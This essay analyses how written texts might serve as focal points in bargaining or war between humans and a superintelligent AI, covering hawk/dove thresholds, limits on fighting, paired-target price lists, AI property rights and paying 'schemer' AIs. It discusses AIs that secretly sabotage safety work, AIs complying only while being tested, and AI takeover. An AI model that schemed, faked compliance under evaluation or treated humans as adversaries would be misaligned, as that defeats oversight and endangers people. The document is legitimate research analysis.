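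Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other one. With enough of these, the whole group switched. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. For a group of Llama 3 agents using the weaker letter, 2 per cent was enough, or one agent in a group of 48. One case with Llama 2 required 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

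A small number of AIs that always kept to a message's terms, or always rejected them, might therefore lead many others to do the same. The outcome would depend partly on whether the terms resembled the stronger letter or the weaker one, and humans might not know which until they had watched the group.

The comparison is loose because the agents had no conflicting interests and cared only about matching. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that AI groups can tip from one convention to another, but cautions that social simulations with language models are still unreliable because the models behave inconsistently. All the agents in a group also ran on the same model, so the results don't show whether AIs from rival companies would converge or whether people could join in.

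### Who would act for humanity

The analysis so far treats humans as a single player who insists or yields. In a real dispute, an AI would have to predict the actions of particular people, such as the officials who could order an attack or the executives who could cut off its computers. If a million people had read a message but none of them made these decisions, the AI would learn little about what the decision-makers would do.

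In the original hawk/dove game, the AI should yield if it thinks the chance that humans will insist is above 50 per cent. Suppose a message says that humans will insist on keeping some territory and that the AI should yield. The AI thinks that officials who had never heard of the message would insist 40 per cent of the time, and that officials who had adopted it would insist 90 per cent of the time. If the AI sees a 1 per cent chance that the officials have adopted the message, the overall chance that they will insist is 40.5 per cent, so the AI should ignore the message. It should yield only if it thinks the chance of adoption is above 20 per cent.

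These probabilities are invented, but they show why writing a better letter may matter less than getting the right people to adopt it. Even adoption might not be enough. If the AI would lose only 0.1 from a fight, the threshold is about 91 per cent, so officials who insist 90 per cent of the time would fall just short, even if the AI were certain they had adopted the message.

Different kinds of text would give an AI different grounds for expecting humans to act.

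| Kind of text | Who would know about it | Who is bound to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Its readers, and perhaps AIs trained on it | Nobody |
| Widely signed declaration | The signers, and people who follow the news | Nobody legally, though signers may lose face by ignoring it |
| Company's published policy | Staff, critics and the company's own AI | The company, usually only for as long as it keeps the policy |
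| Enacted law | Officials, courts, companies and much of the public | Everyone the law covers, including officials |

The letters by Turchin, Miller and colleagues, and Chakrabarti belong in the first row. An AI might know them thoroughly and also know that almost no officials had read them. Its familiarity with a text is not evidence that humans will follow the text.

A declaration with many signatures improves on this because the list of names is public, so the AI and every signer can see who has signed. But the AI would learn less about what an army will do from the signatures of a thousand professors than from that of one defence minister. Even the minister's signature would mean little unless the text named definite terms. A declaration in favour of "peaceful coexistence", for example, would be easy to sign, and few actions would clearly violate it.

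Publicity doesn't make a promise binding. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the structure described in Anthropic's stock market filing gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. According to the article, Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its investor prospectus in 2004. Millions of people came to know the phrase, but it was never legally binding, and critics accuse Google of abandoning it.

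An AI could also look at how companies have treated their published policies. One of the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is about the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. An AI would find evidence here both for and against trusting a company's stated policy, some of it about the kind of promise that a message might contain.

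An enacted law is the strongest of the four, even if no court could punish the AI. In McAdams and Nadler's stolen-cat experiment, knowing the law made people less likely to insist even though the police would do nothing. And if a law forbids officials to shut down any AI that keeps to certain terms, they have reason to obey, because courts can overrule them and prosecutors can charge them. The AI can see this, so it has more reason to expect that keeping to the terms will be safe.

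Laws have weaknesses too. A legislature can repeal them, and a higher level of government can override them. For example, thezvi reports that the bill Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress would have displaced significant parts of state law on AI. A law also applies only within its jurisdiction, so an AI with computers in several countries would have to consider what each government might do. And legislators may pass a law in calm conditions that their successors would suspend in an emergency, when the AI would most need to rely on it.

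### Whether humans would trust the AI to follow it

Even officials bound by law would have some discretion, and how they used it would depend on what they expected the AI to do. If they thought it would ignore the text, they would prepare to fight, and an AI that noticed the preparations would have less reason to keep to the terms.

Experiments among people may be a poor guide to these expectations. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites recent studies in which people behaved differently when playing against AI, for reasons that remain unclear. It examines whether people hold a language model to different standards than a human when either one divides money or rejects an offer on someone's behalf. If they do, officials might consider an act fair when another government does it but provocative when an AI does.

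Developers could run many simulated disputes, with and without the message, and publish how often their models followed its terms. A high rate would give officials a reason to expect compliance, and the AI would know that officials had seen the figures. But an AI that understood the purpose of the tests would have a reason to follow the terms during testing, whatever it planned to do later. Officials could therefore rely on the results only to the extent that they could rule out this kind of strategic compliance.

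## Written limits on fighting

Even if humans and an AI went to war, both might prefer to keep the war within limits. *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966) uses the Korean War to show how enemies can do this. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China. Its enemies did not bomb American bases in Japan or the vital South Korean port of Pusan. Within those limits, both sides fought about as fiercely as armies had in the world wars. They bargained over the limits mostly through their actions, and each knew that if it dropped its restraint, the other could do the same.

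Enemies who bargain in this way can't communicate detailed terms, so Schelling thought their limits had to be simple and conspicuous. Each side can guess that the other might accept "no gas", but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. An army that has used ten nuclear weapons likewise has no obvious reason to stop before the eleventh. Enemies would be unlikely to observe a ten-ton limit on ordinary bombs, but they can recognize the line between ordinary and nuclear explosives even when the explosions are the same size.

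Shorelines and borders also differ in kind from points on a scale. If one army holds an island and its enemy holds the mainland, a landing on the opposite shore clearly ends the arrangement, whereas an advance of another mile on open ground differs only in degree from the advances before it.

Schelling tested this by asking people to play the commanders of two opposing forces. Each had to send troops to a line on a map without knowing the other's orders, and the forces would clash if their lines overlapped or left a gap. On each side, 14 players, about six in ten, drew their line exactly along the river. The remaining players' lines were nearly all different, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash. The map also had several roads, but they didn't help players coordinate, and neither did the crossroads on his other map.

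### When restraint pays

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a coordination problem. His example uses the following payoffs, with the AI's listed first.

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

There are two pure equilibria, one in which both sides limit the war and one in which neither does. Unlike in hawk/dove, both sides prefer the same equilibrium, the one with limits. They may still fail to reach it, because a side that holds back alone gets nothing.

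Let *q* be the probability the AI assigns to humans holding back. If the AI also holds back and fights a limited war, it gets 0.4*q* on average. If it chooses total war, it gets 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is above 50 per cent, and the same is true for humans. Both sides hold back if each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to do so. At 40 per cent, both choose total war, because they expect it to bring 0.18, compared with 0.16 for holding back.

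A message could raise *q* without making anyone more peaceful. Suppose the AI is 80 per cent sure that humans want a limited war, but it can think of two equally likely limits, one sparing cities and the other power stations. If each side would treat a breach of its own chosen limit as total war, the chance that humans will keep to the limit the AI has in mind is only 40 per cent. A message that named one of the limits could raise that chance to 80 per cent, provided both sides expected to use that limit.

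The AI couldn't tell from a promise of restraint alone that humans meant it, just as it couldn't with a demand in hawk/dove. But if humans expected the AI to believe the promise, they would do best to keep it, because they would get 0.4 from mutual restraint and only 0.3 from a surprise attack.

Goldstein's numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If attacking a restrained enemy brought 0.38 instead of 0.3, each side would have to be more than 83 per cent sure of the other's restraint. If it brought more than 0.4, for example because a surprise attack would win the war, the limited war would no longer be an equilibrium and a message couldn't protect the limit.

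### What an AI could spare in return

Schelling thought it mattered whether a limit applied to both sides, because then if one side crossed it, the other could respond in kind. For example, a government has more reason to spare enemy cities if its own cities are in danger. Goldstein argues that in a war between humans and AI, many limits would not apply to both sides in this way.

Any general-purpose AI system might be able to join the fighting, so there may be no clear class of AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for AI sparing human civilians. An AI might have no farms, homes or cities. Its data centres might stand inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing their own people. Armies usually weaken as they move farther from home, which helps keep distant rivals apart, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Biological weapons could kill humans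 without harming software. Even tit for tat, in which each side responds in kind, requires some way to match the two sides' actions.

He also suggests that nuclear weapons may threaten AI systems no more than other weapons do. That seems less convincing than his point about biological weapons, since a nuclear explosion would destroy a data centre and its power lines.

An AI without cities could still have a lot to lose, including computers, chip factories and power stations. Humans could offer to spare some of these if the AI spared hospitals and water supplies. Many such exchanges are possible and none is obvious, so a text could help by naming one. It could do little if the AI had so many copies in so many places that no human strike would hurt it much.

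### An AI territory and published price lists

Goldstein suggests several ways to create the missing similarities. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, or give AI systems physical bodies, so that both sides would have reason to limit certain weapons. Humans could also give AI systems a state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Any fighting might then centre on its borders instead of spreading everywhere.

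Antarctica has the kind of conspicuous shoreline that Schelling had in mind. But an AI would need electricity and chips there, and the border would mean little if copies of the AI also ran in data centres on other continents. Having a territory with everything it needed might also make the AI more powerful, and expected shifts in power can lead to war.

Another of Goldstein's suggestions comes from Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. As Schelling describes it, Szilard proposed in 1955 that the United States should respond to a Soviet invasion of a country it had promised to protect by destroying a Soviet city of an appropriate size. It should publish a "price list" in advance, showing how large a population loss each invasion would bring. Szilard accepted that the Soviet Union would probably destroy an American city in return, and he thought that being willing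 to lose one would show resolve.

Schelling called Szilard's proposal provocative, and argued that people who can discuss wars that would thoughtlessly kill tens of millions should also be able to discuss wars that would deliberately kill hundreds of thousands. His passage is less dismissive than Anne-Marie Slaughter suggests in her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, where she says that he disagreed with Szilard.

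Goldstein would adapt the list by matching each human city to a cluster of computers. Szilard's list was a threat meant to prevent invasions, while Goldstein's would also set out which losses counted as equal once a war had begun. Governments usually don't need such a list because they respond in kind. In Schelling's example, when the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, Americans first thought of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fishing. Humans and an AI may have too few matching things to respond in kind, so somebody would have to write down an exchange rate.

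Such a list of paired targets would suit a written message, because neither side could work out the pairings alone. But the pairings would need to be chosen carefully. If the AI had backed up everything in a cluster, it might willingly give up the cluster to destroy a city. Humans might hesitate to destroy a cluster that their own hospitals relied on, and the AI would know this. The two sides would also need a measure of damage that both could check, or they might disagree about whether half-destroying a cluster was a fair response to half-destroying a city. And publishing the list might make destroying a city seem more acceptable, as long as the attacker was willing to accept the listed retaliation.

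### Whether anyone can invent a limit

Schelling's account casts doubt on the idea of writing limits. He wrote of thresholds in war that for the most part "we don't make them or invent them, but only recognize them". If he was right, a written limit could do little more than point to a threshold that both sides could already see.

The history of nuclear weapons supports Schelling. During Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, the United States officially declared that nuclear weapons had become conventional, but the declaration didn't erase the distinction. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and noted that no country had used one for 19 years. In his preface to the 2008 edition, Schelling counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons but didn't use them. He thought the Korean War had set the precedent, and that using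 nuclear weapons there could have weakened the distinction. In his view, restraint in one war had led countries to expect it more strongly in the next.

But Schelling was writing mainly about enemies who couldn't easily talk. He thought that with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. One of his experiments also shows that people will settle on an invented figure. One player has lost $16 and another has found it, and they keep the money only if their separate claims don't add up to more than $16. A mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 people who answered, some as owners and some as finders, accepted those figures. But they chose only once, while in a war each side could repeatedly test an invented limit with small breaches.

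The first Geneva Convention combined a distinction people already recognized with details someone had to invent. In 1859, the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant saw thousands of wounded soldiers left without care after the Battle of Solferino. He published a book proposing relief societies and an international agreement to protect their work. Five people in Geneva formed a committee to pursue the idea, and in 1864 twelve governments signed a convention protecting the wounded and those who cared for them. Soldiers could already tell a wounded man from one who was still fighting. The red cross on a white background that marked field hospitals had no natural connection to them, and it worked because governments had agreed on it.

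Later agreements added more details of this kind, such as how to mark a hospital roof or declare that a city would not be defended. Schelling was struck by how far countries kept to them in the Second World War, given how brutal the war was in other ways. He noted that the United States had never joined one of the conventions. With no time for diplomacy, it could only accept the available convention or do without one.

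Goldstein expects AI systems to make decisions very quickly, which could leave humans and an AI no time to negotiate once fighting began. Both sides might then use a text that already existed, even if each could think of a better one. Its author's best chance of success would be to start with a difference both sides could already see, such as that between a data centre running weapons and one running hospitals, and invent only the mark that showed which was which.

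### Separating the text from the threat of retaliation

When enemies keep to a written limit, it is hard to tell whether the text caused their restraint. European countries had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned chemical weapons in war, and they did not use gas in battle against one another in the Second World War. Schelling thought the protocol alone did not explain this. He saw it as an agreement they could keep if they chose, enforced by the threat that the other side would use gas too. A commenter on Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts from Schelling's book, offers another explanation. Gas shells were useful only in certain conditions, including the right weather, and a gunner would usually have preferred ordinary explosives.

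Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, tried to separate these effects using wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He regards a treaty as a public record of which equilibrium the parties expect to play. For each pair of enemies, his team judged how well each side had treated the other on matters such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons, using the most recent treaties as the standard for every war. Of 947 judgements based on evidence, 41 per cent found full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance and 21 per cent low compliance. In the other 6 per cent, violations were so serious and frequent that the rule hardly mattered.

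Enemies tended to behave alike. On this four-level scale, the two sides were at the same level in 54 per cent of cases and more than one level apart in only 7 per cent. After accounting for the subject of the rule, the type of government and other factors, Morrow found that states responded to their enemies' conduct between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly when both had ratified (formally accepted) the treaty, which made full compliance somewhat more likely. Before these adjustments, ratification seemed to make almost no difference. He found no effect of joint ratification apart from reciprocity, so the treaties seem to have worked mostly by strengthening the threat of retaliation.

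They may have done this partly by making breaches easier to identify. Among cases where violations occurred, 84 per cent involved clear breaches of the law when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, compared with about half when neither had.

Combined compliance was worst when only one side had ratified, even worse than when neither had. This is the closest parallel in Morrow's data to a message that humans publish and the AI never accepts. The parallel is imperfect, because states choose which treaties to ratify, and those that ratify alone may differ in other ways. Morrow's results suggest that a democracy that has ratified alone may be reluctant to retaliate, though he had few such cases.

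Japan's Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 shows how badly a one-sided rule can fail. The law made air raids on Japan punishable by death, and a Japanese colonel later testified that it was meant to prevent further raids. The raids continued, and in June 1945 one destroyed 22 per cent of the buildings in Fukuoka. On the day the emperor announced Japan's surrender, officers there beheaded 17 captured American airmen under the act.

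Ratification can also reveal what a state intends to do. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. One possible reason is that voters can punish leaders who break a public commitment. An AI might therefore learn something about human intentions from a democracy's ratification, but humans would learn less from an AI's acceptance of a treaty because the AI would have no voters to answer to.

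The Geneva Conventions require protection "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does. But according to the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), states and soldiers still expect restraint to be mutual. People writing a message to an AI would have to decide whether to make its limits conditional. If humans promised to spare certain data centres whatever happened, the AI would have less to lose by attacking hospitals. If the promise depended on the AI's conduct, both sides would need a way to tell when there had been a breach.

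Restraint was very rare when the other side kept committing serious violations. Morrow found only seven cases in which a state that could have retaliated chose not to, all involving the treatment of wounded soldiers. Other states held back because they had little means of responding. North Korea, for example, had almost no way to retaliate when United Nations forces bombed its cities. The bombing was much worse than Morrow's model predicted, and it took place in the same war that Schelling used as his example of restraint, in which the limit on nuclear weapons held. If humans could no longer hurt an AI, a written limit might protect them as little as the laws of war protected North Korea's cities.

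States sometimes showed restraint without a treaty. No treaty on aerial bombing had ever come into force, but states complied with the proposed rules better on average than with the treaties on prisoners, civilians and the wounded. They complied best with the rules on chemical weapons, although Morrow's team counted a state as fully compliant if specialist histories didn't mention it using them. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it, whereas any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian. When individual soldiers disobey orders and break a rule, the enemy may think their government has abandoned it, and retaliate.

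A message would therefore be more likely to work if it set limits that only leaders could break. A single AI that controlled all its machines might prevent unauthorized attacks better than any human general could, since a few people acting alone could blow up a protected data centre. The message might need to include a way for a government to disown such an attack, for example by arresting the attackers, so that the AI did not treat the attack as the end of the agreement. Morrow reports in *Order within anarchy* that violations tend to come early in a war, so both sides would need to know these terms before any fighting began.

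## Proposals for sharing resources and living together

Limits on fighting would matter only if humans and AI failed to agree on how to live together. Several writers have proposed terms for that broader agreement. An AI would have little reason to care about the terms until many people had adopted them, and people tend to change proposals as they pass them on.

### Terms that survive retelling

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum post from about 2024, compares the spread of policies to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a sentence from one to the next until it comes out garbled. A large crowd can share only about five words. "Shut it all down", a call to halt research on smarter-than-human AI, is short enough. It also has familiar precedents, such as nuclear disarmament and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Someone who hears a garbled version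 can work out the original.

This no longer works if the policy is to shut everything down only when AI models show signs of deception. The condition is what the post calls a free variable, a part of the policy that people can adjust to suit themselves. A company could support the policy in public while lobbying for a definition of deception that none of its models met. A cap on computing power has the same weakness, because nobody can easily explain why it isn't ten times higher. A total ban avoids this because, like Schelling's "no gas", it sets the limit at zero, which leaves no amount to argue over.

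Terms are more likely to become focal if they are short, have a precedent and no close rivals, and contain no adjustable numbers. A text can still include numbers if it keeps them separate from the main promise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to ban superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that separates them this way. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I is a flat prohibition based on Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Article II sets the thresholds for computing power. The treaty is between states and contains no terms for an AI, but a message to an AI could use the same layout.

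The argument about free variables applies more to people than to AI. An AI can read the original text word for word even if people have garbled it, but it still has to predict which version officials will act on. Numbers can sometimes work as focal points too. Schelling's players accepted a mediator's split of $11 and $5, but they had only one suggestion and couldn't lobby for another. One commenter on the post doubted that people usually create focal points on purpose. He thought an idea typically spreads first, and people then start coordinating around it without much reflection.

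### The Handshake Protocol and its thresholds

*The Handshake Protocol*, an undated blog post, is an open attempt to create a Schelling point between humans and a superintelligent AI. The AI would manage the economies of towns that volunteered, starting with places in industrial decline such as Flint, Michigan. Residents would get jobs and higher incomes, and people would continue to help the AI with the supply chains it needs for more computing power.

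Towns would pass resolutions before such an AI existed, to spread the idea. Each resolution would attract news coverage and encourage other towns to follow, and the AI would later find all of this in the historical record. The model resolution commits a town to consider AI management if similar towns have done at least 1.5 times as well as a baseline for at least a year and 60 per cent approve. Because the town promises only to consider AI management, it could still reject an AI that met every condition.

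Both numbers can be changed. A town that disliked the idea could ask for twice the baseline, or an AI could offer 1.3 times, and neither figure would need more justification than 1.5 does. The baseline is also adjustable. It comes from similar towns without AI management, and the score combines employment, income, health, life satisfaction and other measures. Residents choose the weights and can revise them every year.

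Suppose the score is a weighted average of employment and income, and comparable towns have 20 per cent unemployment. Employment can then be at most 1.25 times the baseline. If the town reaches full employment and income is 1.8 times the baseline, weighting the two measures equally gives a score of about 1.53, and the AI has succeeded. If employment counts for three-quarters of the score, the same outcomes give about 1.39, and the AI has failed.

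Other thresholds could also cause disputes. The AI may expand to new towns only after scoring above 1.5, and expansion stops if the score falls below 1.2. If the score slips to 1.35 partway through an expansion, the AI could argue that nothing has triggered a stop, while its opponents could argue that it no longer qualifies to expand. The 60 per cent threshold is also ambiguous, because it could refer to votes cast or to all residents. If half the residents vote, 60 per cent of the votes comes from only 30 per cent of the residents.

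A simpler rule would let an AI manage a town's economy for as long as most voters wanted it to. People already know majority voting, and no threshold close to one half is as obvious a choice. But this rule would omit some useful safeguards, such as a freeze on expansion when more than 3 per cent of residents leave each month for three months. The terms that protect people well and the terms that everyone can remember may have to be in separate parts of the text, as in MIRI's treaty.

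*The Handshake Protocol* also claims that cooperation is the dominant strategy for both sides, the best choice for each whatever the other does. If that were true, there would be only one equilibrium, and nobody would need a Schelling point to find it. The incentive to cooperate would come from the AI's dependence on human supply chains. The plan assumes that this dependence will probably have ended by 2040 and deliberately leaves later terms open.

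One of the plan's own precedents illustrates the danger that the strongest party will abandon an arrangement once it no longer suits them. In 1944, 44 countries agreed at Bretton Woods on a system of fixed exchange rates, with gold at $35 an ounce. The price was definite and famous, and the system lasted until 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold.

### Drafts for rushed negotiations

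*Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies*, a forum post, warns that governments and AI companies might divide up space as quickly and with as little knowledge as Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world. Their treaty gave Spain the west and Portugal the east, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. They signed it within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493, although they had no maps of the Americas and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia.

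The post recommends writing "seed documents" now, mainly for the people who will negotiate a settlement. They will be confused and short of time, and could borrow wording from the documents or agree on one because everyone already knows it. An AI might also come across the documents in its training data or help to negotiate the settlement.

The treaty used a single line through the ocean to divide where each side could go. The rule was simple, but the line could have been placed elsewhere. The pope had first put it 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands, and Portugal got Spain to accept 370 leagues west of Cape Verde. The treaty also did not bind England and France, which had not signed it and both later founded colonies in North America.

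People could start with a short list of outcomes that almost everyone wants to rule out, rather than a full settlement. The post's examples include immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. People may find it easier to agree on such a list than on how to divide the galaxy. Some entries are clearer than others, though. Two parties could probably agree on whether someone had forced a person to stay alive, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a society was a "stagnant monoculture", another item on the list.

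Draft documents already exist, such as *The A.I. Accords* (2026), a model international agreement that isn't in force anywhere. Its introduction invites readers to challenge and rebuild it. That is a good way to improve a draft, but it makes the draft less likely to become a focal point, because if a hundred groups rebuilt it, negotiators would have a hundred versions to choose from. People would eventually have to stop revising and endorse one version. Even then, a seed document would only help negotiators choose terms, and would not give a strong party any new reason to keep them.

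### Rights to own and trade

Property and contract rights could supply such a reason. Salib and Goldstein think a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. They would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, and rely on the value of many small trades to keep the peace.

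In Salib and Goldstein's example, a side that attacks while the other holds back gets 5,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than from a surprise attack. This leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but more trades aren't always enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to a party than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. Trade is worth more than a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade, so the parties would have to be very patient or trade very often.

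Even when trade has a higher payoff than a surprise attack, there are two equilibria, lasting peace and mutual attack, as with limited and total war. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that extends the model, adds cases in which humans and AI already depend on each other economically. The last column below, derived from the payoffs in the two works, shows how likely humans must be to hold back before holding back is also the AI's best choice.

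| Situation | AI's payoff from lasting peace | AI's payoff from a surprise attack | How sure the AI must be that humans will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 3,000 | 5,000 | Attacking is always better |
| Moderate economic dependence | 3,500 | 4,000 | Attacking is always better |
| Deep economic dependence | 4,000 | 3,000 | 33% |
| 1,667 trades | 5,001 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 trades | 6,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
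| 10,000 trades | 30,000 | 5,000 | 4% |

A message could hardly make an AI 99.9 per cent sure of anything humans will do, and it is barely needed if the AI only has to be 4 per cent sure. It would be most useful when the required confidence is between these levels, after trade or dependence has changed the payoffs but while each side still has reason to fear an attack.

A law granting these rights could both change the payoffs and act as a message. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if it changed no payoffs, it would signal that humans understood the gains from trade and meant to cooperate. The law also has a strong precedent, since corporations aren't human but can already own property, sign contracts and sue. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* ends with a guess that there is some simple policy on AI rights that people could rally around, but doesn't specify it. One candidate is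 the five-word policy "AIs can own and trade".

Those five words leave out some important exceptions. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, or a comprehensive right to privacy. They would also punish AIs severely for building up the power to harm humans. Each of these rules needs a definition, which lobbyists and AIs could try to change.

*Against Coercion* (2026) contains an equally short rule that is much less likely to be self-enforcing: nobody may interfere with an AI without its consent. Salib and Goldstein examined a weaker right, which would protect AIs from arbitrary shutdown but still let humans exploit them. In their example, humans who exploit a peaceful AI get 5,000 and the AI gets nothing. The humans must give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it attacking and keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better to leave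 it alone. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but if exploitation brought in only 3,999, no version of the right would keep the peace. Rights like these are also hard to trust, because every improvement for the AI is a loss for the humans who promised it.

Trade works only if humans have something to sell. An AI that was better than people at every task might still hire them to maintain its servers if its chips were scarce and more useful to it for other work. But if energy were scarce, people would be using up what the AI needed most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the energy and let people starve. Even if an AI kept hiring people, their wages might be too low to live on.

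### Paying AIs that are unlikely to win

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) discusses offering payment to "schemers", AIs that secretly work against their developers. It focuses on early schemers, which have at most about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. More capable successors would soon replace such an AI and might not share its goals, so it has few good alternatives to a deal.

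Humans would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about. The trustees would probably invest most of the money until there were better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. The AI would have a reason to do so because it would get paid only if humans stayed in control. Humans would have less reason to pay after getting what they wanted, so the foundation, rather than the company, would hold the money.

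Redwood Research doesn't expect this to work on powerful AIs that always want more resources. They would ignore the offer and try to take over, unless perhaps humans offered them a large share of future resources. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* was more hopeful about AIs that value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Humans might be able to dissuade these AIs from taking over by offering them a tiny fraction of future resources.

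A 2026 reply, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, warns that if AI improves very quickly, there may be almost no time between systems so easy to control that nobody needs to pay them and systems too strong to accept what a company can offer. The reply also favours quick payments that humans can't take back. An AI has reason to distrust long-term promises because, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, humans have a lot of control over what it sees and remembers.

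Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small deal that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested with Claude 3 Opus. The model could object to tasks instead of lying about them, and in some versions an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than letting the model take its objection directly to Fish. A way to object may have mattered more than the payment, at least for that model.

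These deals work mainly by changing incentives, and their text matters less. Redwood Research thinks that an AI is unlikely to propose a deal unless the possibility is already salient to it, and that it may be unable to work out a practical one in secret. Humans could work out a deal in advance and publish it, so that both sides have the same one in mind.

A commenter on *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggested removing as many free variables as possible from the AI's side, such as by pricing everything in money or offering a multiple-choice menu, because an AI that haggles may reveal its goals before it has accepted anything. A fixed menu would let it negotiate while revealing very little.

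### Equal shares, existing holdings and a reserve

None of these proposals settles how much humans and AI would each end up with. Three simple rules might: divide everything equally, let each side keep what it has, or set aside a small reserve for humans and leave the rest to the AI. Each rule still depends on what the total includes and who counts as a party, so it has adjustable numbers even though it seems to have none.

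| Rule | What makes it stand out | Disputes about the whole | Disputes about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Symmetry | The Earth, the solar system or everything within reach | Whether to count sides, companies or individual copies |
| Existing holdings | No number needed, and a long history in law and treaties | The date, and who gets what nobody owns yet | Whether AIs can own anything |
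| Small reserve | A natural boundary, such as the Earth | Whether it includes sunlight and nearby space | Whether it must support future or digital people |

Parties with very unequal chances of winning might accept an equal split, depending on how they value resources. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal between the United States and China. In its example, the winner of a race for dominance would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Both would then prefer 5,000 units each to the race as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning.

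The same calculation applies to an AI. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, an AI with these preferences would refuse half but accept about 63 per cent, so it would agree to leave humans a third. An AI that cared only about the total amount would want 95 per cent. Both would reject an equal split, and humans writing a message might not know which kind of AI would read it.

Forethought also stresses that such a deal must come early, since a country that knows it will win has little reason to share. To keep the deal in force, the two countries could expand at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, so that neither gained a decisive lead. These measures would change the countries' incentives, which the words "equal shares" would not do.

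Equal shares also depend on how the parties are counted. If humanity and AI are one party each, humans get half. If every person and every running copy of an AI counts as one, then with 8 billion people and 72 billion copies, humans would get a tenth. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI can replicate as easily as copying and pasting, so it could raise its share by making more copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called "A-corps", which would hold an AI's resources where the law could monitor them. Counting A-corps might be easier than counting copies, but the law would have to prevent one AI from registering thousands of them.

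It is unclear who could make a binding deal on either side. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that a company, or even everyone now alive, has no authority to commit the resources of the far future. Transformer questions whether a deal with an AI in one chat session would bind the same model in other sessions.

What is divided can matter as much as the number of shares. An equal split of the Earth would give humans half the planet, while an equal split of all the solid matter that Turchin counts as easily available could give them the entire Earth.

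Letting each side keep what it has avoids these calculations, and it fits the rule against stealing that Critch expects most civilizations to share. But Salib and Goldstein observe that humans currently own all the computers, so an AI would start without owning even the machines it runs on. It would have little reason to accept unless it could also earn property, so the rule probably needs the contract rights they propose to be self-enforcing. An AI might also argue that what it has includes whatever it controls, such as data centres that humans legally own.

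Spain and Portugal used a version of this rule when they exempted land that already had a Christian ruler. The people living in the Americas had holdings too, but the two kingdoms did not count them as parties to the agreement. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly warns that humans may naturally settle on respecting one another's property but not an AI's. A powerful group of AIs could also settle on respecting only one another's property and not that of humans.

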